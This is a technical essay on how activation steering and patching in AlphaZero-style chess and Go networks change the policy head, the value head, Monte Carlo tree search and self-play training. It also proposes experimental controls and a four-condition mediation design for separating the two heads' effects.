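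The value head's output for the root does not favour any root move. If the researcher applied the intervention in the opening example of the endangered king only at the root, it would therefore normally not change the move played. It could have a small indirect effect in programs that use a position's value to estimate moves the search has not yet tried. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes one in which unvisited moves start from a reduced version of the parent's value. A higher root value would then make the search somewhat quicker to try new moves, but it would raise the estimates for all untried moves equally.

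AlphaZero itself changes the root prior during training by mixing in random noise. Trudeau and Bowling give the formula P = (1 − ε)p + εd, where p is the policy head's output and d is the noise. With ε = 0.1, which Sandmann and colleagues list for Leela's training games, a prior of 0.8 cannot fall below 0.72.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, made a much larger change to the prior at the root. They trained small AlphaZero programs on 19×19 Go and on 9×9 Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. A hand-written module identified moves that make or stop an immediate threat. In forced positions, it replaced the network's prior with its own scores for these moves and removed all others. The rest of the tree used the network's normal priors, and the module never influenced the value head.

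| Network trained without the module | Gomoku, module off | Gomoku, module on | Go, module off | Go, module on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head's probability for correct tactical moves | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of visits to those moves | 5.0% | 66.5% | 0.3% | 71.8% |
| Required defences played | 13.8% | 100% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

With 32 simulations, the module changed the visits and the moves played but not the network's outputs. As Li and colleagues point out, the near-perfect defence was guaranteed because the search had no other moves to choose from. The experiment is more useful for showing that play can change completely without any change in what the network computes.

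A gentler version of the module kept every legal move and added a bonus to the logits of tactical moves, which is closer to what steering does to a policy. On 1,500 Gomoku positions of unfamiliar types, this version found about 97% of the defences when the networks were untrained, but only 55% to 61% after training. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the networks' sharper priors after training, which a bonus of limited size no longer outweighed. The largest bonus in Gomoku is 2.4, which raises a move's prior from 1% to 10%. That may be enough if the remaining probability is spread over many moves, but a rival move that began at 80% would still have 73%.

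Changing the prior at every position can also change Q, even if the value head's output for each position stays the same. Suppose steering makes the policy favour attacking moves throughout the tree. The search will then also spend fewer visits on the opponent's quiet defences. With a small search budget, it may miss the best defence and overrate the attack. If the researcher steered the policy only at the root, the search would examine the opponent's replies as usual.

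### A changed prior in Leela

Sandmann and colleagues measured most clearly how changing only the priors affects the move played. They ran Leela's normal engine on the forgotten and solved puzzles, then ran it again with the policy taken from the trunk's second-to-last layer. This replaced the priors at every position in the tree but kept the full network's value head. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the engine played the first move of the solution.

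| Node budget | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, second-last layer | Solved, normal policy | Solved, second-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

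With one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the normal policy fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. The advantage of the earlier layer's policy on these puzzles falls from 43.7 percentage points to 21.6 at 8 nodes, 2.8 at 128 and 0.2 at 2,048. With 8 nodes, the earlier layer's policy does almost as well as the normal policy with 32. The priors therefore mainly affect how much search the engine needs to find the solution.

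On the solved puzzles, search recovers much sooner from using the earlier layer's policy, with most of the 23.3-point loss gone by 8 nodes. This is probably because that policy still gives the solution a median probability of about 0.47, so the search tries it early. In forgotten puzzles, the normal policy gives the solution a median probability of only 0.16.

In the DsaGi puzzle, the policy gives a rook check a higher prior than Black's winning capture, but the value head rates the capture about 1.7 higher. Once the search has tried the capture, the prior can't offset such a large difference for long, so a few nodes can be enough for the search to favor the capture.

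Puzzles exaggerate how quickly search removes the effect of a changed prior, because one move is clearly better than the rest. The forgotten puzzles also come from a set in which the network plays the later moves of the solution well. In a quiet middlegame with several nearly equal moves, the two-move calculation suggests that the same change in the prior would affect the move played at much larger search budgets. Sandmann and colleagues did not run search with the steered network, so their results don't show how steering against a concept would affect the move played, especially since steering would probably change the values too.

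### Shifting the values together

Suppose an intervention raises every evaluation in the tree by 0.3 from White's point of view. Every visited move's Q then rises by 0.3 when White is to move and falls by 0.3 when Black is to move. The selection rule depends only on differences between scores, so the shift cancels for visited moves at every depth. In the formula of Grill and colleagues, α moves by the same amount as q, so the shares stay the same. The engine would report a much better position for White but could play the same moves at any search budget.

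An equal shift in the moves' values may not cancel out when some moves are unvisited. In AlphaZero as Trudeau and Bowling describe it, unvisited moves start with a Q of 0, which stays fixed when the other values shift. Suppose two moves have priors of 0.95 and 0.05, and c is 1.5. If the first move's value is −0.1, the search tries the second after 13 visits to the first. If the first move's value is raised to 0.2, the search tries the second after 35 visits. When unvisited moves start from a reduced parent value, as in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, an equal shift also changes that starting value, so it should cancel much more closely.

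The shift also does not cancel when the search reaches finished games, because Leela scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly, without using the network. If White could either repeat the position for a draw or play on with a true value of −0.2, repeating would be better. The shift raises the estimated value of playing on to +0.1 but leaves the draw at 0, so White would play on.

Leela has a built-in setting, "contempt", that changes the values in a similar way. It adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss for an assumed difference in strength between the players, so that a stronger player can avoid drawish positions against a weaker one (Lc0 blog, 2023). Because the adjustment depends on how drawish a position is, it affects some moves more than others. The setting leaves the policy unchanged, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 nodes to get the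 intended result. With the priors in the two-move example, a search of that size can overcome a move's lower prior if its value is about 0.02 higher.

Lc0 also reports that an older setting, which changed only the score for a draw, had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. The post doesn't explain why, but if the main openings lead to draws about equally often, the change would have shifted their values by similar amounts and left the differences between them mostly unchanged.

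### Shifts that follow the side to move

Many concept directions, such as "my king is safe", describe the player to move. If a researcher adds the same direction at every position in the search, it describes White's king on White's turns and Black's king on Black's. Suppose it raises the value by 0.1 for the player to move. One move below the root, the opponent is to move, so the evaluation falls by 0.1 from the root player's point of view. Two moves below, it rises by 0.1, and the sign keeps alternating with depth.

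How much of this shift remains in Q depends on the positions the search has reached. If a move has a single visit, its Q falls by the full 0.1. If another move has 60 evaluations at odd depths and 40 at even depths, most of the shift cancels and its Q falls by only 0.02. The intervention therefore slightly penalises rarely visited moves, which favours moves that already have many visits. An intervention with the opposite sign would encourage the search to try less-visited moves. Either effect could change the move played, although neither has much to do with king safety.

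To make White's king look safer throughout the tree, a researcher would need one direction for positions with White to move and another, describing the opponent's king, for positions with Black to move. Even then, the shift in value would cancel out when comparing moves, unless the network's response to the directions varied from one position to another.

### Errors in one part of the tree

An intervention can also raise the values in only some branches. Whether more search helps then depends on how many positions are affected. If the intervention adds 0.3 to only the first position after a move, the error contributes 0.01 to the move's average after 30 visits. If it adds 0.3 to every position after the move, the average stays 0.3 too high however long the search continues. In the two-move example, adding 0.3 throughout A's branch would put A ahead of B in value, and more search would only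 increase A's share of the visits.

The value head's ordinary mistakes show how a wrong value can change the move played. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it chose a move other than the solution in 49, although Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them. In most of the 49, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search spent few visits there. The prior alone could not have excluded the solution, because with these settings the search treats each untried root move as a certain win until it has evaluated that move.

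A calculation shows how such an error can persist. Suppose the solution has a prior of 0.16 and appears to be worth −0.8, while the alternatives together have a prior of 0.84 and a value of 0. With c = 2 and 861 visits, the median length of these searches, the solution would get about 11 visits. The search recovers only if those few visits reach positions that the value head evaluates correctly.

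In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) examined errors of this kind in Leela, using chess endgames with three and four pieces, for which databases give the correct result of every move. Over about 20.7 million positions, the policy of a strong network made 47,586 mistakes that changed the result, while a search with 400 simulations made 714. In one position, the policy gave a drawing queen move a slightly higher prior (0.107) than a winning move (0.097). The value head rated the winning move at 0.35 and the drawing move at 0.01, and the winning move became the best-rated one after a few simulations.

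Search took longer to correct errors in the value. In another endgame, the policy correctly preferred a winning pawn move to a drawing king move (0.356 to 0.348), but the value head rated the drawing move higher (0.146 to 0.105). The search chose the drawing move up to 1,600 simulations. The pawn move's value rose sharply at about 2,200 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and the engine played the pawn move from about 2,700. In a third position, both heads favoured a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to choose a winning one.

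A longer search does not always correct a value error. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo with an exact solver on Go endgame puzzles. With a strong network, KataGo's success rate first rose and then began to fall as they increased the search budget from 100 toward 102,400 visits.

In one puzzle, the only winning move gained visits and then lost them, and a losing move with a low prior received almost all the visits beyond 25,600. In another puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its values for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so they did not distinguish those moves from the winning ones.

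The difference is probably due to which positions the searches could reach. In the chess endgames, a deeper search found positions that Leela evaluated correctly, and those values corrected the average. The Go puzzles can take dozens of moves to resolve, and KataGo seems to have made similar errors through much of the tree. An intervention applied at every position could resemble the Go case, since the search would have only the results of finished games to correct the altered evaluations.

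## Can an effect on search become part of the network through training?

Training can build at least part of an effect on search into the network, because both heads learn from games played with search. An intervention that changes the search during self-play therefore also changes what the next network learns. In small Gomoku and Go programs, part of such an effect remained after researchers switched the intervention off. But Leela's policy still misses many winning moves that its own training search would find.

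### How the effect reaches each head

If a researcher raises the prior of attacking moves throughout self-play, the search visits those moves more often, and training adjusts the policy head to predict the new visit shares. Li and colleagues call this target teaching. The program also plays attacking moves more often, so its games pass through different positions and may end differently. Li and colleagues call this second effect trajectory teaching, and it can affect both heads because both learn from those games.

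Any shift in visits changes the policy head's target, but a small shift may leave the game unchanged. In the version of AlphaZero that Trudeau and Bowling describe, self-play picks moves at random only early in the game and then always plays the most visited move. From then on, the intervention changes the game only when it changes which move has the most visits.

An intervention's effect on search can build up over successive rounds of training when moves are equally good. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) points out that visits are roughly proportional to priors when all values are equal. Suppose an intervention adds 0.5 to the log-odds of move A over an equally good move B, and both start at 50%. After one round, a network that learns the visit shares exactly will give A 62% without the intervention. The intervention then adds another 0.5 to the log-odds in each round,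 so after four rounds the network gives A 88% without it.

If B is the better move, the search counteracts an intervention that favours A. With 800 simulations, an exploration constant of 1.5 and Grill and colleagues' formula for visit shares, a B that leads by 0.2 in value keeps at least 73% of the visits however strongly the prior favours A, provided the search tries B at all. If B leads by only 0.02, the search lowers A's log-odds by at most 0.48 per round, so an intervention that adds 0.5 per round gradually shifts the policy towards A. The calculation assumes fixed values and perfect learning, but it suggests that the network will most easily learn preferences between nearly equal moves.

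Training builds the effect into the weights only if the network has to match the new targets without the intervention. If the researcher also left an activation edit on while computing the training loss, the network could match the targets with the edit's help, and the preference might disappear once the edit was removed.

The value head is less likely than the policy head to learn an intervention's effect, because it is trained on the results of games. An intervention that raises every evaluation by 0.3 for White mostly cancels out in the search, so the games and their results change little, and the next value head should not learn the shift. But an intervention that changes how both sides play can change the results. Suppose an attack wins 40% of games against good defence and 60% when the search overlooks the best reply, with no draws. A value head trained on games with the weaker defence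 should output +0.2 for the attacker instead of −0.2. It would predict those games correctly but overrate the attack against a better defender.

*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a search modified to influence what AlphaZero-like chess engines learn in training. One of its parameters controls how many self-play games end in wins, draws and losses, which changes the value head's targets without directly modifying the network.

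Developers have also had to stop unwanted search effects from entering the policy head. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* that a policy trained on visit counts is likely to copy the search's exploration as well as its assessment of the moves. In KataGo, Wu mixes 25% random noise into the root prior and forces a minimum number of visits to each move the search has tried, because the search might otherwise miss a good move with a poor first evaluation. Most of these forced visits go to bad moves, so before training Wu subtracts the visits that the ordinary selection rule would not have made. This keeps the policy head from learning them.

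A temporary change to the search can also have lasting benefits. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) added older search techniques only at the start of training and reports significantly higher ratings in three board games, but the ratings don't show which head improved.

### Tactical guidance in Gomoku and Go

Li and colleagues used the tactical module described earlier to test directly whether a network keeps an effect that began in the search. In each of three repetitions, they trained three networks from identical starting weights: one without the module, one with the version that adds bonuses to tactical moves, and one with the version that removes all other moves in forced positions. They then tested the networks with the module off and on.

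The Gomoku network had 8 blocks of 512 channels and trained on 3,200 games with 64 simulations per move. The Go network had 4 blocks of 64 channels and trained on about 1,300 games with 128 simulations per move, so it is a very weak player. The table gives the percentage of required defences that the programs played.

| Training | Module during the test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
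| Without the module | On | 100% | 99.4% |
| With the version that removes moves | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| With the version that removes moves | On | 100% | 99.6% |

Defence improved to nearly perfect between the first and last rows. With the module off, about a seventh of that improvement remained in Gomoku and about a third in Go. The rest depended on the module being present during the test, so comparing only those two rows would overstate how much the networks learned from training with it.

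The version that only added bonuses trained the networks about as well as the version that removes moves in this final test, so the learning did not depend on removing moves. A separate Gomoku comparison gives weaker evidence that the two versions train networks equally well. It tested all three networks from one repetition on the same 271 positions. After training, the network from the version that removes moves defended correctly in 17.3% of them, the network from the bonus version in 8.1%, and the network without guidance in none. Before training, all three had scored between 1% and 3%.

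The guided networks seem to have learned particular patterns more than a general rule about threats. On the 1,500 Gomoku positions of unfamiliar types mentioned earlier, the network trained with the version that removes moves defended correctly in 67 and the unguided one in 48. With that version switched on, every network defended correctly in 1,461, so the positions were not too hard to solve. Three repetitions are too few to estimate how much the results vary from one training run to another, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

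### Did the guidance also change the value head?

Li and colleagues do not report measuring whether the module's effect on search became part of the network through training. The module acted only on the prior, but it changed the games from which the value head learned, so the value head could have changed too.

In Go, most of the learned effect seems to be in the policy. The unguided network gave tactical moves 0.3% of its probability, and the two kinds of guided network gave them about 22% and 24%. With the module off, their searches gave those moves 23% and 24% of visits, so the values redirected few visits toward or away from them.

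The Gomoku result is less clear. The policy's probability for tactical moves rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, but the rate of correct defence nearly doubled. Li and colleagues think that guidance reordered moves already close to the top and that the search amplified the small difference. A better value head could also have produced some of the improvement, since the search used both heads. Running the search with one network's priors and the other's values would help separate these explanations.

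It is also unclear how much the networks learned from changed targets and how much from changed games. Li and colleagues proposed but did not run an experiment that would test each combination of guided or unguided positions with guided or unguided visit targets. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) makes a related separation using versions of MuZero. One version uses deep search to compute the training targets but not to choose moves, and another uses it only to choose the moves that generate training data.

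### Search before representation in Hex

An earlier study, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, suggests that search can use a concept in Hex before the network represents it. The study followed an AlphaZero agent for 9×9 Hex through 21 training checkpoints. The network had 8 layers of 512 neurons, and the search used 64 nodes. For each of nine concepts, the study compared when probes began to detect the concept with when the agent began to use it in play.

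The simplest concept is the bridge, two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. In the behavioural test, the opponent takes one cell and the agent loses unless it replies in the other. A search can find this reply without the network representing bridges. It tries a different move, reaches a position where the opponent completes a winning chain, and receives the exact score for a loss. The search then shifts visits toward the reply that avoids the loss. If training copies those visits into the policy, it can encourage the network to develop features that recognise bridges.

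The order of events fits this account. On average, results on the behavioural tests began to improve before those on the probes, and both levelled off near the end of training. The agent also passed more tests with search before the policy head passed them alone. This second comparison is more convincing because it uses the same tests with and without search. In the first, the researchers defined the start of learning as a 5% improvement over the initial score, which may not mean the same thing for a probe as for a behavioural test.

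The researchers write that concepts appear to originate with the search. But they claim no causal link between the representations their probes found and the agent's play, because they did not change either one to test its effect on the other. They also did not check whether the agent misplays the boards on which a probe fails to find the concept. The scores for the correct move began to stand out before the agent reliably chose it, so some useful information may have developed earlier than the pass rates suggest.

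Li and colleagues switched the guidance on and off during training, which gives their experiment the controlled comparison that the Hex study lacks. However, they measured only move probabilities, visits and play, and they say their evidence does not address how the network represents concepts internally. Neither study therefore shows a concept passing from the search into the network's representations.

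### Why Leela still misses the forgotten puzzles

If training copies what the search finds, Leela's policy should play moves that its search would reliably choose. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running Leela's training search on the forgotten and the solved puzzles. For each position, the shares of visits that the search gives to the possible moves are the target that training would have used.

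| Measurement | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of visits on the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Solution is the most visited move | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Policy's median probability for the solution | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Policy loss at the final output | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Policy loss at the second-last layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |

The policy loss measures how badly the policy predicts the visit shares. Training on forgotten puzzles would have pushed the policy strongly toward the solutions, so the training objective is not the reason it misses them. Sandmann and colleagues argue that such positions most likely never occurred in training, so training never corrected the policy's preference for safe moves, which works well elsewhere. The puzzles come from human games on Lichess, and a strong program playing itself may rarely reach similar positions.

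This explanation is plausible, but Sandmann and colleagues did not look for similar positions in the training games. The losses in the table also fit a weaker explanation. The last layer lowers the loss by about 0.50 on solved puzzles and raises it by about 0.51 on forgotten ones. If the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of position, training will favour that layer's change whenever positions like the solved puzzles are more common. Positions like the forgotten puzzles could then occur fairly regularly without training correcting the policy on them.

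The test also used the finished network to guide the search. Self-play with an earlier network could have reached the same position and missed the solution, which would have made the training target wrong. Sandmann and colleagues say in their discussion that the network can learn only from what the search finds, which is limited by the prior.

Further training on different positions does recover some missed moves. *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained BT4, the larger Leela network, for another 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search. BT4 originally chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions from a set of 100,000 puzzles. The version of the training with the best retention corrected 1,595 of these. It corrected about 41% of the positions where BT4 had given the solution a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where the probability was below 5%. Without search, training can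 reinforce only moves that the policy sometimes plays. Leela's usual training may not have this limit, because search can find less likely moves.

The value head changed in the same direction. In positions where training corrected the move, the median predicted win probability minus loss probability rose from 0.02 to between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on the version. Where the move stayed wrong, the median stayed near 0.18. Training updated both heads directly, so this does not show a change spreading from one to the other. The rise also looks small compared with the change in the policy head, which gave the recovered solutions an average of 36 to 42 percentage points more probability. If each solution were worth 0.5 more than the moves it replaced, the Bellman equation would imply a rise in value of about 0.2.

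The researchers also trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, which raised its accuracy on unseen puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%. Evidently, the network can learn many of the moves it had missed through such training. But its playing strength without search fell by about 258 rating points, which they attribute to training on a fixed set of positions instead of positions from its own games.

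## How should an experiment separate the effects?

Most experiments on two-headed networks changed the trunk but scored only the policy, so they can't show whether the value head's output changed too. A better experiment would record both heads' outputs and the move the search plays, for the same intervention on the same positions. It would also need controls that don't favor either head, and a way to change the input to one head at a time during search.

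### What to record

| Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Change in expected score | A shift from draws to decisive results, and changes close to a certain win or loss |
| Change in the win, draw and loss logits | Any effect on the choice of move |
| Divergence between the move distributions | Which moves gained, and whether they were good |
| Log-odds of a named move | Changes among the other moves |
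| Share of top moves changed | Any shift too small to reorder the first two moves |
| Values of the positions after each move | How likely the policy is to choose each move |
| Visit shares | Whether the change came from the priors or the values |
| Played move at several node budgets | Shifts in visits that leave the leader in front |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to compute many metrics, because a metric takes little computation compared with running the network. When the metrics give conflicting results, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most, partly because a network's components add to its logits roughly linearly. Their advice concerns language models, which have one output. In a two-headed network, a conflict between the value and policy results may be what the researcher is looking for,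 so the researcher shouldn't trust the move logits over the value. Within each head, the preference for logits still makes sense.

Suppose a move has only one alternative, and an intervention lowers its probability from 70% to 55%. Its log-odds fall by 0.65, from 0.85 to 0.20, but the move is still the most probable. The table compares this with two other cases that also have a single alternative.

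| Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-odds | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Top move changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | −0.65 | 0.047 | No |
| 51% | 49% | −0.08 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 5% | 2.7% | −0.65 | 0.008 | No |

A count of changed top moves would include only the 51% move, even though its log-odds changed about an eighth as much as the others'. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that metrics with a threshold can make a real contributor look unimportant, or give all the credit to whichever one crosses the threshold.

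The divergence has a different weakness, which is that it can vary widely for the same change in log-odds. It is less than a fifth as large in the third row as in the first, although the loss in log-odds is the same. Halving a small shift also cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so weak effects look weaker than they are. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that divergence stayed nearly flat under small disturbances and then rose steeply, and suggested that the metric itself may produce some of this pattern. The divergence is also never negative, whereas a change in log-odds has a sign, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out. An experiment can therefore use divergence to detect a change in the policy and log-odds to find its direction.

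Researchers can measure a specific move's log-odds against one rival move or against all other moves together. Jenner and colleagues compared the correct move with all the others. Patching one layer at the square where the player's second move would land lowered the correct move's log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

An intervention can also improve a move's log-odds relative to the top move just by making the policy less certain. In the DsaGi puzzle, the winning capture is 1.20 below the policy's top move in log-odds. Halving every logit would cut this gap to 0.60 without adding any information about the capture. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in language models and recommend checking the individual answers as well as the difference between them. In chess, a researcher could check whether obviously bad moves gained probability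 too.

Poupart and colleagues remove illegal moves and rescale the policy over the legal ones in the same way at every stage of their experiment, so changes in the logits of illegal moves don't affect the results. A researcher should compute the network's value for the position after each move both with and without the intervention. Weighting the unaltered values by the altered policy shows how much the evaluation should change if only the choice of move has changed. The altered values are the ones a search would use if the intervention were active at every position.

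Leela's default search stops early once no other move can overtake the most-visited one, as Sandmann and colleagues note. This saves time in play, but two searches with the same budget can then have different lengths. Switching the feature off makes their visit shares easier to compare.

### A common scale for the two heads

A change of 0.1 in expected score can't be compared directly with a change of 0.65 in log-odds, because they have no common unit. Normalising both effects could help. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the effect of patching one component by the effect of changing the whole input, so 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it had the full effect.

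The same calculation works for each head. Suppose altering a chess position lowers the correct move's log-odds by 4.0 and the value head's win-minus-loss logit by 2.0. Copying one square's activations from the altered position into the original lowers them by 2.4 and 0.2. That square accounts for 60% of the effect on the policy but only 10% of the effect on the value. Each percentage becomes unreliable when the alteration barely changes that output, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

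The effect of steering can't be expressed as a fraction of the effect of a whole alteration, but it can be compared with the average effect of random directions. If a concept direction changes the value logits four times as much as the average random direction does, but changes the move's log-odds only 1.2 times as much, it mainly affects the evaluation.

### Controls

Random directions of equal length show the effect of an arbitrary disturbance of that size. They are a weak test, because most of a random disturbance may lie in directions that neither head responds to. A concept direction that is chosen in advance and is no better than random has about a 2% chance of having a larger effect than all 50 random directions. But if a researcher tries 31 such concepts, the best of them will beat all 50 about 38% of the time. The researcher therefore needs to choose the concept on one set of positions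 and test it on another. Poupart and colleagues divide their puzzles into separate groups for fitting the vectors, tuning them and evaluating them.

Directions of equal length can also differ in how much they affect either head. A researcher could adjust the strength of each direction until they all change the policy by the same divergence, and then compare the changes in value. Poupart and colleagues already set their strengths this way, so they would only need to record the value as well. A researcher could also match the changes in value and compare the changes in policy.

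A placebo direction represents a related property that often accompanies the concept. It is a harder test, and the pin direction failed it. For king safety, a researcher could compare removing a pawn that shelters the king with removing a pawn on the other side of the board. Both removals lose a pawn, so an equal fall in value would suggest that the evaluation reflects material. The two removals might still affect the policy differently, so the researcher should compare them on both heads.

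Steering at a range of strengths in both directions helps to separate the concept's effect from general damage. Suppose steering by +0.5 raises the value logit by 0.06, and steering by −0.5 lowers it by 0.14. Half the difference between these changes, 0.10, is the part that reverses with the steering. Half their sum, −0.04, is the part that is the same in both directions, which is what damage to the network would look like. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of language models that play a board game, used such a range, with several strengths at each of six layers, to test a direction that represents whose turn it is. It concluded that this direction does not by itself determine the move, a negative result that would have been much less convincing at a single strength.

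Zhang and Nanda give a reason to be suspicious of effects that appear only at high strengths. They corrupted a language model's input either by adding random noise to the key words or by replacing them with similar words. When they looked for the layers that recall facts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. In another task, an attention head that normally helps the model appeared to hurt it when they used noise. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, and a long steering vector could do the same.

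Patching activations from an altered position into the original tests whether the original activations were necessary for the output, while patching the other way tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. When either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing just one may change nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. If the policy head had such a backup for king safety and the value head did not, removing the main feature would appear to affect only the evaluation. Patching in both directions would make this mistake less likely.

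### Matching positions by margin

How often an intervention changes the top move depends on how close the top two moves were beforehand. Suppose two interventions each lower the top move's log-odds over the second move by 0.65. A researcher tests one on quiet positions, where 60% have log-odds below 0.65 before the intervention, and the other on puzzles, where 20% do. The first intervention will change the top move in 60% of positions and the second in 20%, although they are equally strong.

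To compare the rates fairly, the researcher can sort the positions into narrow bands by margin, compare the two interventions within each band, and use the same band weights for both. To compare rates of changed moves at larger node budgets, the researcher must also match the positions by the difference in value between the leading moves, since this strongly affects how much search is needed to overturn the prior. To compare effects on the evaluation, the researcher should use positions with similar starting values, so that one sample doesn't contain more positions in which the value has little room to change.

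Running the intervention and its control on the same positions matches the margins, but narrow margins can still hide part of the difference between their effects. In Sandmann and colleagues' test of the look-ahead entry, cutting it displaced the correct move about five times as often as the control did. But in 14.7% of puzzles, cutting it lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1, which was more than ten times as often as the control did. The count of changed moves therefore understates how much more the look-ahead entry matters.

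### Choosing positions without hiding the result

To make altered positions for patching, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates from each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept only those that reduced the probability of the correct move to below 10%. They also rejected any that raised the predicted win probability minus loss probability by more than 0.1, because such changes often worked by making another move, such as capturing a queen, extremely good. They then chose the remaining candidate that changed a weaker network's policy least.

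Sandmann and colleagues used a stricter rule for the value, which had to fall by more than 0.1. For forgotten puzzles, they replaced the 10% threshold with a fall of at least 1 in the correct move's log-odds, because the correct move already had a low probability. Every alteration in their data therefore made the correct move less likely and the position worse. Under Jenner and colleagues' rule, an alteration could leave the value unchanged, but it could not change the value and leave the correct move's probability high. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* also looks for alterations that change the best move.

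These rules suited a search for look-ahead, and they don't prevent a patch on a single square from affecting one head more than the other. They also help in comparing the heads on the normalised scale, because that comparison requires the whole alteration to change both outputs. Repeating the experiments and recording the value alongside the policy would allow that comparison with little extra work. Finding whole alterations that affect only one head would require different selection rules.

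Researchers can select alterations by their effect on the concept, without regard to the network's outputs. For example, they could keep every alteration that lowers Stockfish's king-safety term by a fixed amount and leaves material unchanged. They would then report how often only the value changed, only the top move changed, both changed, or neither did.

An experiment could also use pairs of positions built to have the same best move but different expected results, or the same expected result but different best moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* did something close to the second, using 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the location of one opponent piece. Each board had a single best move, which was different for the two boards in a pair. Without patching, the model played the best move for its own board in 72 pairs and the best move for the other board in 10. After the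 researchers copied in activations from the other board at layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 pairs. General damage would rarely produce that move, so this is stronger evidence than a count of changed moves. The study's controls follow Zhang and Nanda's recommendations.

Reporting results with and without a selection criterion shows how much the criterion matters. For example, cutting two look-ahead entries displaced the correct move in 44.4% of puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues report that the rate fell to 32.2% without that condition.

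### Altering one head at a time during search

These methods can show how an intervention affects each head, but not how much each head contributes to a change in the move played. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, in which a changed activation reaches only one chosen component and all others receive the original. Applying it to the two heads during search gives an experiment with four conditions.

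At each position the search reaches, the program runs the trunk twice, once with the intervention and once without. It then gives the altered activations to the policy head only, the value head only, both heads or neither. The search algorithm stays the same. Running the trunk twice takes about twice as much computation, so each condition should get the same node budget rather than the same amount of time.

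The logic comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into parts that pass through different intermediate variables. Zhang and Nanda treat activation patching as a form of it and credit Pearl (2001) and Vig and colleagues (2020). Here the cause is the intervention, the intermediate variables are the outputs of the two heads, and the outcome could be a named move's share of visits. Let Y(p, v) be that outcome, where p is 1 if the policy head receives the altered activations and 0 otherwise, and v is defined the same way for the value head.

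| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Direct effect of the policy path | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) |
| Direct effect of the value path | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) |
| Interaction | Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) |
| Total effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) |

The two direct effects and the interaction add up to the total effect. A positive interaction means that altering both heads has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of altering each alone.

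### An invented example

Suppose White can play an attacking move, A, or a move that shelters the king, B. The unaltered network gives A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3, and A's value is 0.10 higher than B's. An intervention that increases the represented danger to White's king makes the priors equal and B's value 0.05 higher than A's. With fixed values, an exploration constant of 1.5 and the earlier approximation for two moves, the search would distribute its visits as follows.

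| Heads given the altered activations | Share of B, 100 simulations | Played move | Share of B, 1,600 simulations | Played move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% | A | 8.7% | A |
| Policy only | 34.9% | A | 15.3% | A |
| Value only | 37.8% | A | 61.6% | B |
| Both | 58.1% | B | 75.0% | B |

With 100 simulations, the policy path adds 15.4 percentage points to B's share, the value path adds 18.3 and the interaction adds 4.9. With 1,600 simulations, they add 6.6, 52.9 and 6.8 points. The value path adds much more in the longer search, although the intervention's effect on the network is the same.

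The played move is a cruder measure than the visit shares. With 100 simulations, neither path changes the move on its own, so a researcher who looked only at the move would attribute the whole change to the interaction. The visit shares show that each path already shifts visits towards B in this search. With 1,600 simulations, altering the value head is enough to change the move.

Because of the interaction, the policy head's contribution also has no single correct size. Altering the policy head adds 15.4 points when the value head is unaltered and 20.3 points when the value head is altered too. Reporting all four conditions avoids choosing between these figures.

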